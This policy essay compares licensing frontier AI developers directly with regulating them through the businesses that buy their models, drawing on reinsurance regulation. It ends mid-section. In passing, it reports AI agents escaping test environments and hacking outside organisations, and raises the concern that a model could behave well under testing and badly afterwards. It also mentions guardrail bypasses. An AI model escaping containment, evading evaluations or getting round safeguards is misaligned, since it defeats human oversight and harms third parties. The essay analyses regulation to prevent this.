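# Direct and Indirect Licensing of Frontier AI Developers, and What Reinsurance Shows

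## What is being licensed, and through whom

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains some of the most capable AI models. A government can gain some control over these companies by licensing them, so that a developer needs a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model. It can instead regulate the businesses that buy from them, for instance by allowing those businesses to use only models from approved developers and by accepting another country's approvals.

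The choice between the two methods has mattered more since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, each disclosed that AI agents had breached their test environments and hacked outside organisations. The European Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but few other governments have a large enough market or enough staff to try the same.

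Insurance regulators have long used both methods. American states license reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) that want to operate as local companies, and they regulate most foreign reinsurers indirectly, through the insurers that buy from them. Their experience is the closest thing we have to a test of the indirect method.

### Two supply chains

An AI model usually passes through several organizations before it reaches the end user. The developer trains it. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, runs it on its servers and rents out access. A deployer is a business or public body that uses another company's model in its own products or work. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, give the example of SAP and Salesforce, which add AI features to the business software they sell. The end user, such as a clerk who drafts letters with the software, may not know whose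 model it uses.

One company can hold several of these positions. Amazon hosts other developers' models and trains its own. Developers also sell to the public through their own apps, with no deployer in between. And a deployer can become a developer by changing the model enough, though nobody has settled how much is enough. Any scheme that puts different duties on sellers and buyers needs to settle this. Hacker and colleagues find two readings of the European Union's AI Act on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. One is that even light fine-tuning makes a business a "provider", the Act's word for a developer, at least for the part it changed. The other, which they prefer, is that only a change that significantly alters the risk does so, such as stripping out the safety layers. A Californian bill used a cruder test, whether a business had spent $10 million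 on fine-tuning. That test is clear, but it misses a business that makes a model dangerous for less.

The reinsurance chain is shorter. A policyholder buys cover from an insurer, which passes part of the risk to a reinsurer and is called the cedent in that transaction. The reinsurer may pass risk on to other reinsurers. According to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate, the reinsurer ordinarily has a contract only with the cedent. A householder whose roof has blown off claims from her insurer, and the insurer bears the risk that the reinsurer won't pay its share.

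A reinsurer's failure could ordinarily reach the public at home only through cedents, so a regulator who controls what cedents may buy controls the whole route. Controlling deployers covers only part of the route from an AI developer to the public, because developers also sell directly to end users.

A parliament can easily write a rule for the first link even when that link is a foreign company, and international law often permits it, but making the company obey is harder. Hacker and colleagues count perhaps two to four "developer states" in the world and class most of the rest as "deployer states", which use models trained elsewhere. A small deployer state usually cannot get hold of the people responsible for a breach or seize the company's assets, because both are abroad. Its ordinary inspectors and courts can enforce rules against the local hospital or bank that uses the model.

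Deployer states have other options. Those with large markets can threaten to shut a foreign company out, which is roughly the European Union's position. A state can also demand localisation, requiring part or all of the supply chain to be inside its borders. American insurance regulators once had a similar rule that reinsurers must have a local presence, but agreements with the European Union and the United Kingdom have since removed it for reinsurers that meet certain financial standards.

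The argument from reach supports the indirect method strongly for Portugal or Kenya, less strongly for the European Union, and hardly at all for the United States, where the best-known frontier developers have their headquarters. An American case for the method would need a different argument.

### The two methods and their parts

The home regulator is the authority where the supplier is based, and the host regulator is the authority where people use its product.

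Under direct licensing, the developer itself needs a regulator's permission to train or release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one example, the MONITOR Act, a bill before the United States Senate that would forbid the release of an advanced model without approval.

Indirect licensing means regulating the developer only through conditions on those who buy from it. In reinsurance, for example, an American insurer that buys cover from an unlicensed foreign reinsurer can generally count that cover in its regulatory accounts only if the reinsurer sets assets aside to guarantee payment. The rule binds the insurer, and the reinsurer complies because it wants the business.

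Accredited procurement, the strictest form of indirect licensing, allows deployers to use only models from developers on an approved list. If a health ministry approved five developers and forbade hospitals to use models from any others, a sixth developer would not be breaking the law, but it would have no hospitals as customers.

Mutual recognition is an agreement between countries to accept each other's approvals in place of their own. Reinsurance again has something close to this. According to the NAIC, the agreements just mentioned let a European or British reinsurer sell to American insurers without posting the usual guarantee if it has at least $250 million of its own funds and enough capital under its home solvency rules.

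Mutual recognition is possible under either method, since two countries that license developers directly could honour each other's licences. But a host regulator that builds its approved list from foreign approvals depends on home regulators to examine developers. If none do, the host must examine them itself, from further away and with less leverage.

No single published text appears to propose the whole indirect design for AI, and the version examined here combines parts from several sources. Hacker and colleagues argue that deployer states should enforce rules against local deployers and cooperate on standards that will then affect developers. Conditions on buyers and the recognition of foreign supervision come from reinsurance. Current American drafts include government-registered evaluators, whose findings an approved list could draw on. The combination therefore has no author who has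 defended it against critics, and some practical questions remain open, such as who keeps the list and who pays for the checks.

### Permission for what?

People who argue about "licensing AI" often have different permissions in mind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. That position could have referred to any of several permissions.

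A licence to train is permission to start or continue making a model. Only this kind of licence can prevent a dangerous model from existing. The regulator has to decide before there is anything to test, so it must judge plans, computing power and security arrangements. Among the main bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating such a licence. It would let a federal testing body hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into development.

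A licence to release comes later, when testers can examine a finished model. Its weakness is that it does not cover developers' internal use of their models, which often begins before anyone outside has access. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that frontier models now write their companies' internal code. The SAFE draft addresses this gap by requiring tests before internal use as well.

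A licence for the company as a whole resembles a bank charter. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, that is explicitly modelled on national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would need reapproval every ten years and that executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. Such a charter tests governance and character but reveals little about whether a company's next model can break into a power station, so Jayapal's framework also requires separate approval for high-risk systems before release.

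When the government approves auditors, it vets the people who check the developer, but the developer itself needs no licence or other permission. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill of this kind that Anthropic has circulated. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each large developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers. To block a model, the Department would have to persuade a federal judge.

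Accredited procurement could rest on a list of chartered companies, of approved models, or of models that a registered evaluator has passed. It works poorly for a licence to train, because a host regulator can refuse models whose developers lacked a training permit at home, but the training is over by the time a buyer appears.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal licence for frontier developers. A presidential order of June 2026 set up government review of models before release for companies that volunteer, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the testing framework. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump that month is also voluntary, and the signatories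 have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Hashim and colleagues call approval before release the administration's current approach, which may describe the practice but not a legal duty. California, New York and Illinois have approved laws that make developers publish safety frameworks, and CSIS found that, as of June, only the Illinois law among these required outside evaluation. The European Union regulates developers directly without licensing them. Since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that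 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, and its AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation. A Commons committee has called for a bill and a separate regulator, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The Prime Minister has so far asked companies to be transparent and promised to seek an international agreement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. China's interim measures of August 2023 on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that are capable of swaying opinion, and they exempt models that a company develops without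 offering them to the public there.

The American position could change soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several frontier AI bills that members are still drafting or reworking. AP expects passing legislation to be difficult, because Congress moves slowly and the President is hostile to anything that might hinder the industry.

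### A test for the indirect method

Indirect licensing matches direct licensing if, and only if, it covers the same harms, yields the same information and can stop the same conduct. A regulator can do little about a danger if it lacks the power to act or learns of the danger too late. If indirect licensing falls short on any of the three, it is second best and somebody else needs to cover the gaps, though it may still be the best option for a country that cannot license a foreign developer.

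Coverage is the range of harms a rule applies to, and direct rules can leave gaps too. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But it applies only to systems that a company offers to third parties, and only to incidents outside structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A fair comparison therefore sets a well-drafted licence against a well-drafted purchasing rule, so that the quality of the drafting doesn't decide the result.

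Information concerns what the regulator can find out and when. A licensing authority can withhold permission until the developer discloses its test results and incident logs. A deployer knows only what its supplier disclosed and what it noticed itself, so a host regulator that works through deployers needs a contract clause or a cooperative home regulator to learn more. Being close to the developer does not by itself give a regulator this information. The Commons committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, and about half concern information, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of developers' safety claims, and mandatory incident reports.

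Home and host regulators differ in their power to stop a developer. A licensing authority in the developer's own country can forbid the training run or the launch, while a host regulator can strike the developer off its list, which ends lawful sales to deployers in that country. The developer may then change its conduct to regain those sales, or it may decide that the market is too small to be worth the effort. The committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied and distributed them widely. Banning purchases of such a model a month after its release would do little to stop its use.

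## The case for licensing developers directly

Supporters of direct licensing argue that if nobody can recall a model once it has spread, the government must be able to refuse a license beforehand to the company that holds the model.

The best-known early version of this argument is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper with 24 contributors, some employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that frontier models are harder to regulate than ordinary products because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly in training, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread quickly. A regulator that can only punish breaches afterwards acts too late to address these problems.

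They propose requiring a licence to deploy a model, and possibly a second licence to develop one. To get the first, a developer would show before a wide release that its model meets safety standards, much as a drug company does. They doubt that this is enough, because a model can be stolen before launch and developers use models internally before selling them. A licence to develop could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Requiring permission this early is less common but has precedents. American law requires a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, assess their security risks and accept inspections.

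In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. The first condition looks much closer to being met now. There are documented cases of AI agents breaking into outside organisations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The second condition, that other kinds of regulation are inadequate, is still disputed.

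Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, adds a licensing stage before training. Microsoft could need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI could need one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith also describes a lighter version with a single licence at release, which the regulator would grant only if the developer had trained the model safely and securely. This would reduce paperwork and still give developers a reason to take care during training. But if a rival state had already stolen the model from a badly protected data centre, refusing the licence would not undo the theft.

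Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, considers whether to regulate models or companies. Many schemes select models by the amount of computation used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead select companies, for instance by their spending on AI research and development. A company's security and internal use of AI affect every model it makes, and under this approach it could not escape the rules by training a model just below a threshold. They do not propose licensing, and a government could adopt their test without requiring licences, but the test gives supporters of licensing a more stable way to decide who should need one.

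### One approval, step by step

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a much more detailed scheme, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. The scheme would include a new federal agency for AI. Suppose a developer is planning its next model.

The developer first reports how much computation it expects to use. If the figure is below 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no model had crossed when the scheme appeared, the developer can normally go ahead. Above that threshold, it must apply for permission to train. The application describes the model's design and training data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts examines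 the application before training can start.

The board uses a developer's predictions to decide how much security the developer needs, which gives the developer a reason to be accurate. If it predicts too much, it pays for protection it doesn't need, and if it predicts too little, it risks a pause. This incentive is useful when the regulator knows less than the developer does.

During training, the developer tests the model at the agreed points. If the results fall outside the margins, the developer has to revise its later predictions and may have to tighten security. If the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast, the board can halt the run.

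Meanwhile, the agency and the developer agree on what the developer will have to show about the finished model. The agency takes the lead in drafting the requirements, and the developer in planning the tests. In aviation, such requirements are very exact. For example, a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it reaches 400 feet above the runway.

Once training ends, the developer runs the tests and tries to draw out the model's worst behaviour. The agency has full access to the model. It watches some of the tests and repeats a sample of them, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones. Over time it also builds its own private tests.

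The board then decides whether to approve the release. If the developer can't show that the model meets a requirement, it can offer more evidence or change the model, which means repeating many of the tests. It can also ask for a narrower release, such as one limited to its own staff. An approval lists the permitted uses, and any other deployment is illegal.

Monitoring continues for as long as the model is on the market. The developer reports incidents and works with the agency to retest the model as people find new ways to draw more capability from it. Inspectors visit, and the agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the approval. Revocation works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but for models that the public can download, the agency has to rely almost entirely on its decision before release.

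*Certified Safe* also grades twelve obstacles to its own scheme, five of them as "deep", meaning that the scheme needs significant further work to succeed. Two of the five are fundamental, because nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model or how to test reliably for each one. AI has no equivalent of the 1.2% climb. Until it does, an approval would be good evidence of a developer's security and candour, but weaker evidence that the model is safe.

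Another deep problem is that a developer might show the regulator one model and deploy another. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators found out after an employee defied his instructions and told them. With AI, the regulator could be deceived even if the company is honest, because a model could behave well during testing and badly afterwards.

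The computation threshold will also become outdated. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a standard test. As methods improve, dangerous models may fall below the threshold, and if the agency lowers it, it will also cover many harmless models. This is a good argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based test.

*Certified Safe* cites a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. Aviation's overall safety record is still very good, but it took decades of accidents and investigations to build.

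### The proposals in Congress

Three current American proposals would give the government some power over developers. They differ in who decides and how easily anyone can stop a model.

| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Time limit | Power to block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July 2026) | Private verifiers assess the largest developers; the Secretary of Commerce issues emergency orders | Developers' published reports, incident reports, continuing assessments | No approval before release, so no deadline for one | Commerce can suspend or restrict development or deployment if catastrophic risk is imminent |
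| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | The National Security Agency (NSA), under rules written by the Commerce Department | Access to the model, with details of training, safety tests and release plans | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 | Release generally waits until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators report; a federal judge decides | Regular reviews of each large developer | 72 hours for evaluators to report certain imminent dangers | Commerce must obtain a court order |

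Only the American AI Security Act comes close to requiring a licence to release a model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes its main terms. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. This would cover the hacking skill a model needs to escape a test environment, but not a tendency to escape. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model.

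The default is a serious weakness, because an understaffed NSA could lose its power to block a model simply by being slow. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, the same as the NSA's maximum review period. According to *Certified Safe*, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A deadline still has a purpose, because without one an agency could block a product by never answering.

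The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would license verifiers but not developers. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from using models internally. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. According to a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), the bill ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development, which is similar to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea.

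According to BillTrack50, the bill's emergency power covers development as well as deployment, so on paper Commerce could act earlier than the NSA could under Gottheimer's bill. But the risk has to be both catastrophic and imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that helped develop the idea of independent verification, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

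Anthropic's draft would make it even harder for the government to act, since Commerce would have to persuade a judge. That protects developers from a careless or vindictive official. But it could also delay action by days in an emergency, and the judge would decide a highly technical question on evidence mostly from the company and its evaluators.

The proposals also differ on who is competent to test. Anthropic and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act rely on private organisations, which may depend on developers for their fees. Gottheimer says that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is strong for weapons, because some of the information testers need is classified. It is less persuasive for ordinary software security, where private researchers regularly find faults that companies have missed.

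Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House referred it to committee on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The states have not filled the gap with licences. The three state laws on safety frameworks also require incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but they do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Published accounts conflict on whether a Californian bill, SB 813, became law in 2026, so it would be unwise to cite it as existing law until the official record confirms it. As first proposed, the bill would have had state-approved organisations certify AI models,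 which is closer to licensing auditors than to licensing developers. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that place new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

### Control without a licensing law

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could restrict a model without any of these bills. Voluntary reviews under the presidential order of 2 June gave agencies up to 30 days with a new model. MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

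Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence by another route, export controls. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department sent Anthropic a letter demanding export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Mills calls this the first direct use of American export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also restricted.

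An export licence is narrower than a licence to train or release a model, because it governs what leaves the country. But American export law can treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an export-control order may affect which of a company's own employees can work on a model.

Critics complained that nobody knew the criteria. The department can send such a letter to a single company without first publishing a general rule, so other developers could not tell what would prompt one. The reported reason doesn't help them much. *Certified Safe* observed in 2024 that researchers were publishing many new ways around models' safeguards every month. If having a guardrail that someone can bypass is enough to justify a licence, almost every model of that period would have needed one. There must have been a further test, perhaps of how dangerous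 the models were once the guardrails failed, but developers could only guess what it was.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a public rule controlling exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The threshold was crude, but any developer could tell whether a model exceeded it.

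In the department's defence, a letter is quick, and publishing the exact weakness that prompted it could help attackers. What happened in June is still some of the best evidence for a licensing statute. When officials are frightened enough, they will restrict a model with whatever power they have, and a statute could at least set out the criteria beforehand and give developers a way to appeal. Passing a law would not be enough. Gottheimer's bill, for example, leaves much of the detail to regulations that Commerce has yet to write.

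### Objections and replies

The constitutional objection is that requiring a licence to release a model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require government permission before publication. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could make a similar argument.

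Defenders of licensing can answer that model weights perform functions as well as express ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but gave the government more room to regulate what the code does. A rule about whether a model can break into a power station seems to regulate function more than opinion. A rule about disinformation, which Anderljung and colleagues included among their examples of dangerous capabilities, would be much harder to defend. How courts would treat model weights remains uncertain.

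The procedure matters too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to bear the burden of proof in a prompt court hearing. If similar standards applied to AI, Gottheimer's deadline and Anthropic's judge would help a scheme survive a court challenge, although each makes it easier for a dangerous model to get through. The scheme in *Certified Safe*, whose board can keep asking for more evidence, would be more vulnerable.

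Another objection concerns who may create a licence. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. This is a problem for a president who wants to build a licensing system out of old statutes, but much less of one if Congress enacts the system in clear terms.

A more practical difficulty is the shortage of expertise, since, as Smith points out, the people who understand machine learning are mostly in industry and universities. The Commerce Department has experience with export controls, and the Department of Energy has national laboratories and knows how to handle nuclear secrets, but neither is an obvious choice to run licensing. Smith also thinks that speed may be the most important quality in a regulator, which is hard to reconcile with the long examination in *Certified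 Safe*. The best reply is that very few companies train frontier models, so an agency could concentrate its experts on a handful of applications a year. It could not do this if it had to supervise every business using AI.

A regulator that depends on industry for its knowledge may start to see things as the industry does. The 737 MAX also illustrates this risk, because the FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring officials to wait before joining companies they regulated, rotating staff, using independent experts and including a wide range of groups in rulemaking. These precautions are sensible, but the waiting periods would make hiring harder for an agency that already struggles with it.

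Licences can also protect the companies that already have them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing in 2023, which made this suspicion hard to dismiss. *Certified Safe* rates the burden on small firms as a shallow problem, because the computation threshold exempts most of them, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for those it covers. These measures help small firms that stay small, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would still face the full process just as its costs were highest. *Certified Safe* treats the related danger, that delays could lose the United States its lead in AI, as one of the deep problems, and nobody has a good estimate of how large that loss would be.

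Finally, a licence has little force abroad. Even the United States has no power over a developer in China. Gottheimer's proposals reflect this limit. He would have the NSA examine powerful models before developers release them. His second bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It would restrict the Chinese developers' American customers rather than license the developers themselves.

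## The case for regulating developers through their customers

Most countries have the same problem with every frontier developer that the United States has with Chinese ones. They can still regulate what their own hospitals, banks and ministries use, and developers that want to sell to these customers will have to meet the conditions.

### A purchasing rule, step by step

The main parts of an accredited procurement scheme are fairly easy to work out. Suppose Kenya, which has no frontier developer, wanted one.

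Parliament would start by requiring deployers, such as hospitals, banks and ministries, to use an AI model in their work only if its developer is on an approved list. Many deployers never deal with the developer, though. For example, a clinic may buy software that summarises doctors' notes from a company that rents the model from someone else. The requirement therefore has to cover the software company too, which should tell the clinic in writing which model it uses and when that changes. If the software company is also abroad, this written confirmation may be the only evidence a Kenyan inspector has.

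A government office would keep the list. It could list developers, which is less work, or models, which is more exact but requires a new decision at every release. A reasonable compromise is to list the developer and require a recognised evaluator to test each new model before Kenyan deployers switch to it.

A small office should be able to check the entry criteria. It could ask for proof that the developer is approved in its home country, a recent outside evaluation, evidence of security against theft and a record of past incidents. It could also make the developer promise to tell Kenya about serious incidents when it tells its home regulator, because Kenya might otherwise learn of a breach from the newspapers.

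Kenya would then name the foreign regulators whose approvals it accepts. In December 2026 it would have little to choose from, since neither the European Union nor the United States licenses developers. If Congress passed Gottheimer's bill, Kenya could accept models that the NSA had reviewed. Until it did, Kenya's list would have to rely mostly on private evaluators.

Each deployer would keep a record of which models and versions it used and when, along with its suppliers' confirmations. Inspectors would compare these records with the list, as a food inspector compares a butcher's receipts with a list of licensed slaughterhouses. They wouldn't need to know much about machine learning, which is probably the scheme's greatest administrative advantage. But a supplier might promise an approved model and quietly switch to a cheaper one, so the office would need a few technical staff for spot checks.

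The rules would also have to cover changes to approved models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that businesses that modify a model can make it more capable or weaken its safety features, sometimes by accident. A hospital supplier that removes the safeguards is no longer using the model the evaluator tested. The listing should state which changes void the approval.

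A deployer would face penalties for using an unlisted model unless its supplier had lied, in which case the supplier should face them instead. Kenya could leave much of the enforcement to existing regulators, since a bank supervisor, for example, can already punish banks.

The only penalty that reaches the developer is removal from the list. The office should give its reasons and let the developer reply. For an ordinary breach, it could forbid new contracts and give existing users several months to switch. For an urgent danger, it might have to stop all use at once, but losing an important system overnight can also put a hospital's patients at risk. The threat of removal is weaker if deployers have few other suppliers.

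### Why small countries could enforce it

*Global AI Governance—Part 2*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, makes the best argument that such a country could enforce its rules. They note that European data protection law has worked poorly against large technology companies, which had market power and information that regulators lacked. They expect both problems to be milder among deployers. Adapting a model takes about as much effort as developing ordinary software, so small and medium-sized companies can do it, and few of them should become powerful enough to resist a regulator.

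Small companies are also less likely to unite in favour of weak enforcement, because a business that pays to follow the rules wants the authorities to catch competitors that don't. Hacker and colleagues therefore think governments can rely partly on private lawsuits. They also expect regulators to face less competition for staff from a few rich companies, and fewer officials to leave for jobs at the companies they regulated.

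The argument about power is convincing, but somebody has to inspect this large number of weak companies. Williams and colleagues think regulating every business that modifies models may be impractical and could stifle innovation, because these businesses are numerous, diverse and multiplying. There must be even more businesses that use models without changing them. An approved list helps, because checking a list takes far less skill than assessing a model's safety. A government could also begin with the hospitals and banks it already inspects.

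Hacker and colleagues concede that deployers cannot reduce every risk from general-purpose AI. They want deployer states to influence developers as well, but they do not propose an approved list. They think only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their laws abroad alone, and that the rest should cooperate through the international bodies that set technical standards, where each national body usually has one vote. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that meets recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law. A small country that helped write such a standard could influence what developers have to do to sell in Europe.

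This is a clever way for a small country to use Europe's power, but one vote may not count for much, because standards take a lot of technical drafting and developers can afford to send more engineers than Kenya can. Hacker and colleagues accept that other countries may struggle to form a coalition as strong as the EU. Still, their two ideas work well together, because an international standard could supply the criteria for an approved list and local inspectors could make deployers follow it.

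Another reason for optimism is that developers accept conditions when their access to customers depends on doing so. Reddy makes this point in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* about the American reviews that began in June. The government helps choose the "trusted partners" that get a new model early, so developers can gain a commercial advantage by taking part. The government's benchmark for cyber capabilities is secret, and a developer must ask to find out whether the framework covers its model. Reddy acknowledges that a developer could decline if it expected no further action from the government, but considers this unlikely. However, the United States could threaten these companies in many other ways, so their cooperation with it is only weak evidence that they would cooperate with Kenya.

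### Certifying countries

In a more ambitious version, countries check each other's regulators and restrict trade with countries whose regulators fall short. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries meeting agreed minimum standards and leave each country's regulator to deal with its own companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them.

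The ban would cover more than Kenya's purchasing rule does. For example, if a carmaker used a model from an uncertified country in its navigation system, participating countries could refuse the car.

International bodies already do something similar for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

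Trade bans often fail because each country would rather others bore the cost of enforcing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the ban a condition of certification. A country that kept importing from uncertified countries could then lose its own certificate. Enforcement would be the default, and countries that wanted to avoid it would have to agree to change the rules. But such a strict agreement would be harder to start, and if an important market left, other members might follow.

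The organisation could also monitor companies for small countries that request it, while each country imposed any legal penalties. This would spread the considerable cost of expertise across countries. In late 2024, Hacker and colleagues put the planned budget of the EU's AI Office at €46.5 million and that of the British AI Safety Institute at €116 million.

Trager and colleagues' proposal combines direct and indirect licensing. Under the standards they sketch, a certified country would license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Their example threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies. Licensing would be indirect between countries, but every country with a frontier developer would have to license that developer directly. The proposal is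 good support for accepting foreign approvals, but it doesn't suggest that purchasing rules can replace licences everywhere.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major players. Whether the United States was one of them would matter a great deal. The United States has no federal licence for developers, so it would fail the standards in the 2023 sketch today. If a group of deployer states set up the scheme without it, they would have to ban American models, and the ban might well hurt them more than the developers. If the United States were a founding member, a ban on models from countries that fail the standards would put great pressure on everyone else.

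The ban would also be hard to enforce at the border because a model, unlike a car, can cross it as a download. Trager and colleagues expect that export controls would have to adapt. Powerful countries might also use the organisation's inspections to learn about each other's best companies. Leaving inspection to domestic regulators reduces that danger, but the organisation then has to trust their reports.

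### Regulating only uses

A purchasing rule differs from regulating only the uses of AI, though the two are easy to confuse. Supporters of regulating only uses see a model as a general-purpose tool, and think the law should deal with people and companies that use it harmfully, such as a doctor who misdiagnoses or a bank that discriminates. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models.

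Suppose a hospital wants software to read X-rays. Under a rule on uses, the hospital could choose any developer, but it would have to show that the software is accurate and that doctors supervise it properly. Under accredited procurement, software that met these requirements would still be illegal to buy if its developer was not on the approved list. The list makes the developer's security and internal conduct conditions of sale, which a rule on uses does not do.

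The case for regulating uses is strongest where the harm depends on the setting. A hospital, for example, knows its patients, while an AI developer cannot foresee every clinical use of its model. But the hospital's software supplier cannot easily find faults inherited from the underlying model. Williams and colleagues likewise think that businesses that modify models may lack the access or information to deal with the resulting risks, and they expect some rules on the original developers to be necessary.

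Rules on uses could even make products less safe. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, explains how. Its writer co-wrote a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that models one company making a general-purpose model and another adapting it for a particular market. Each company decides how much to spend on safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

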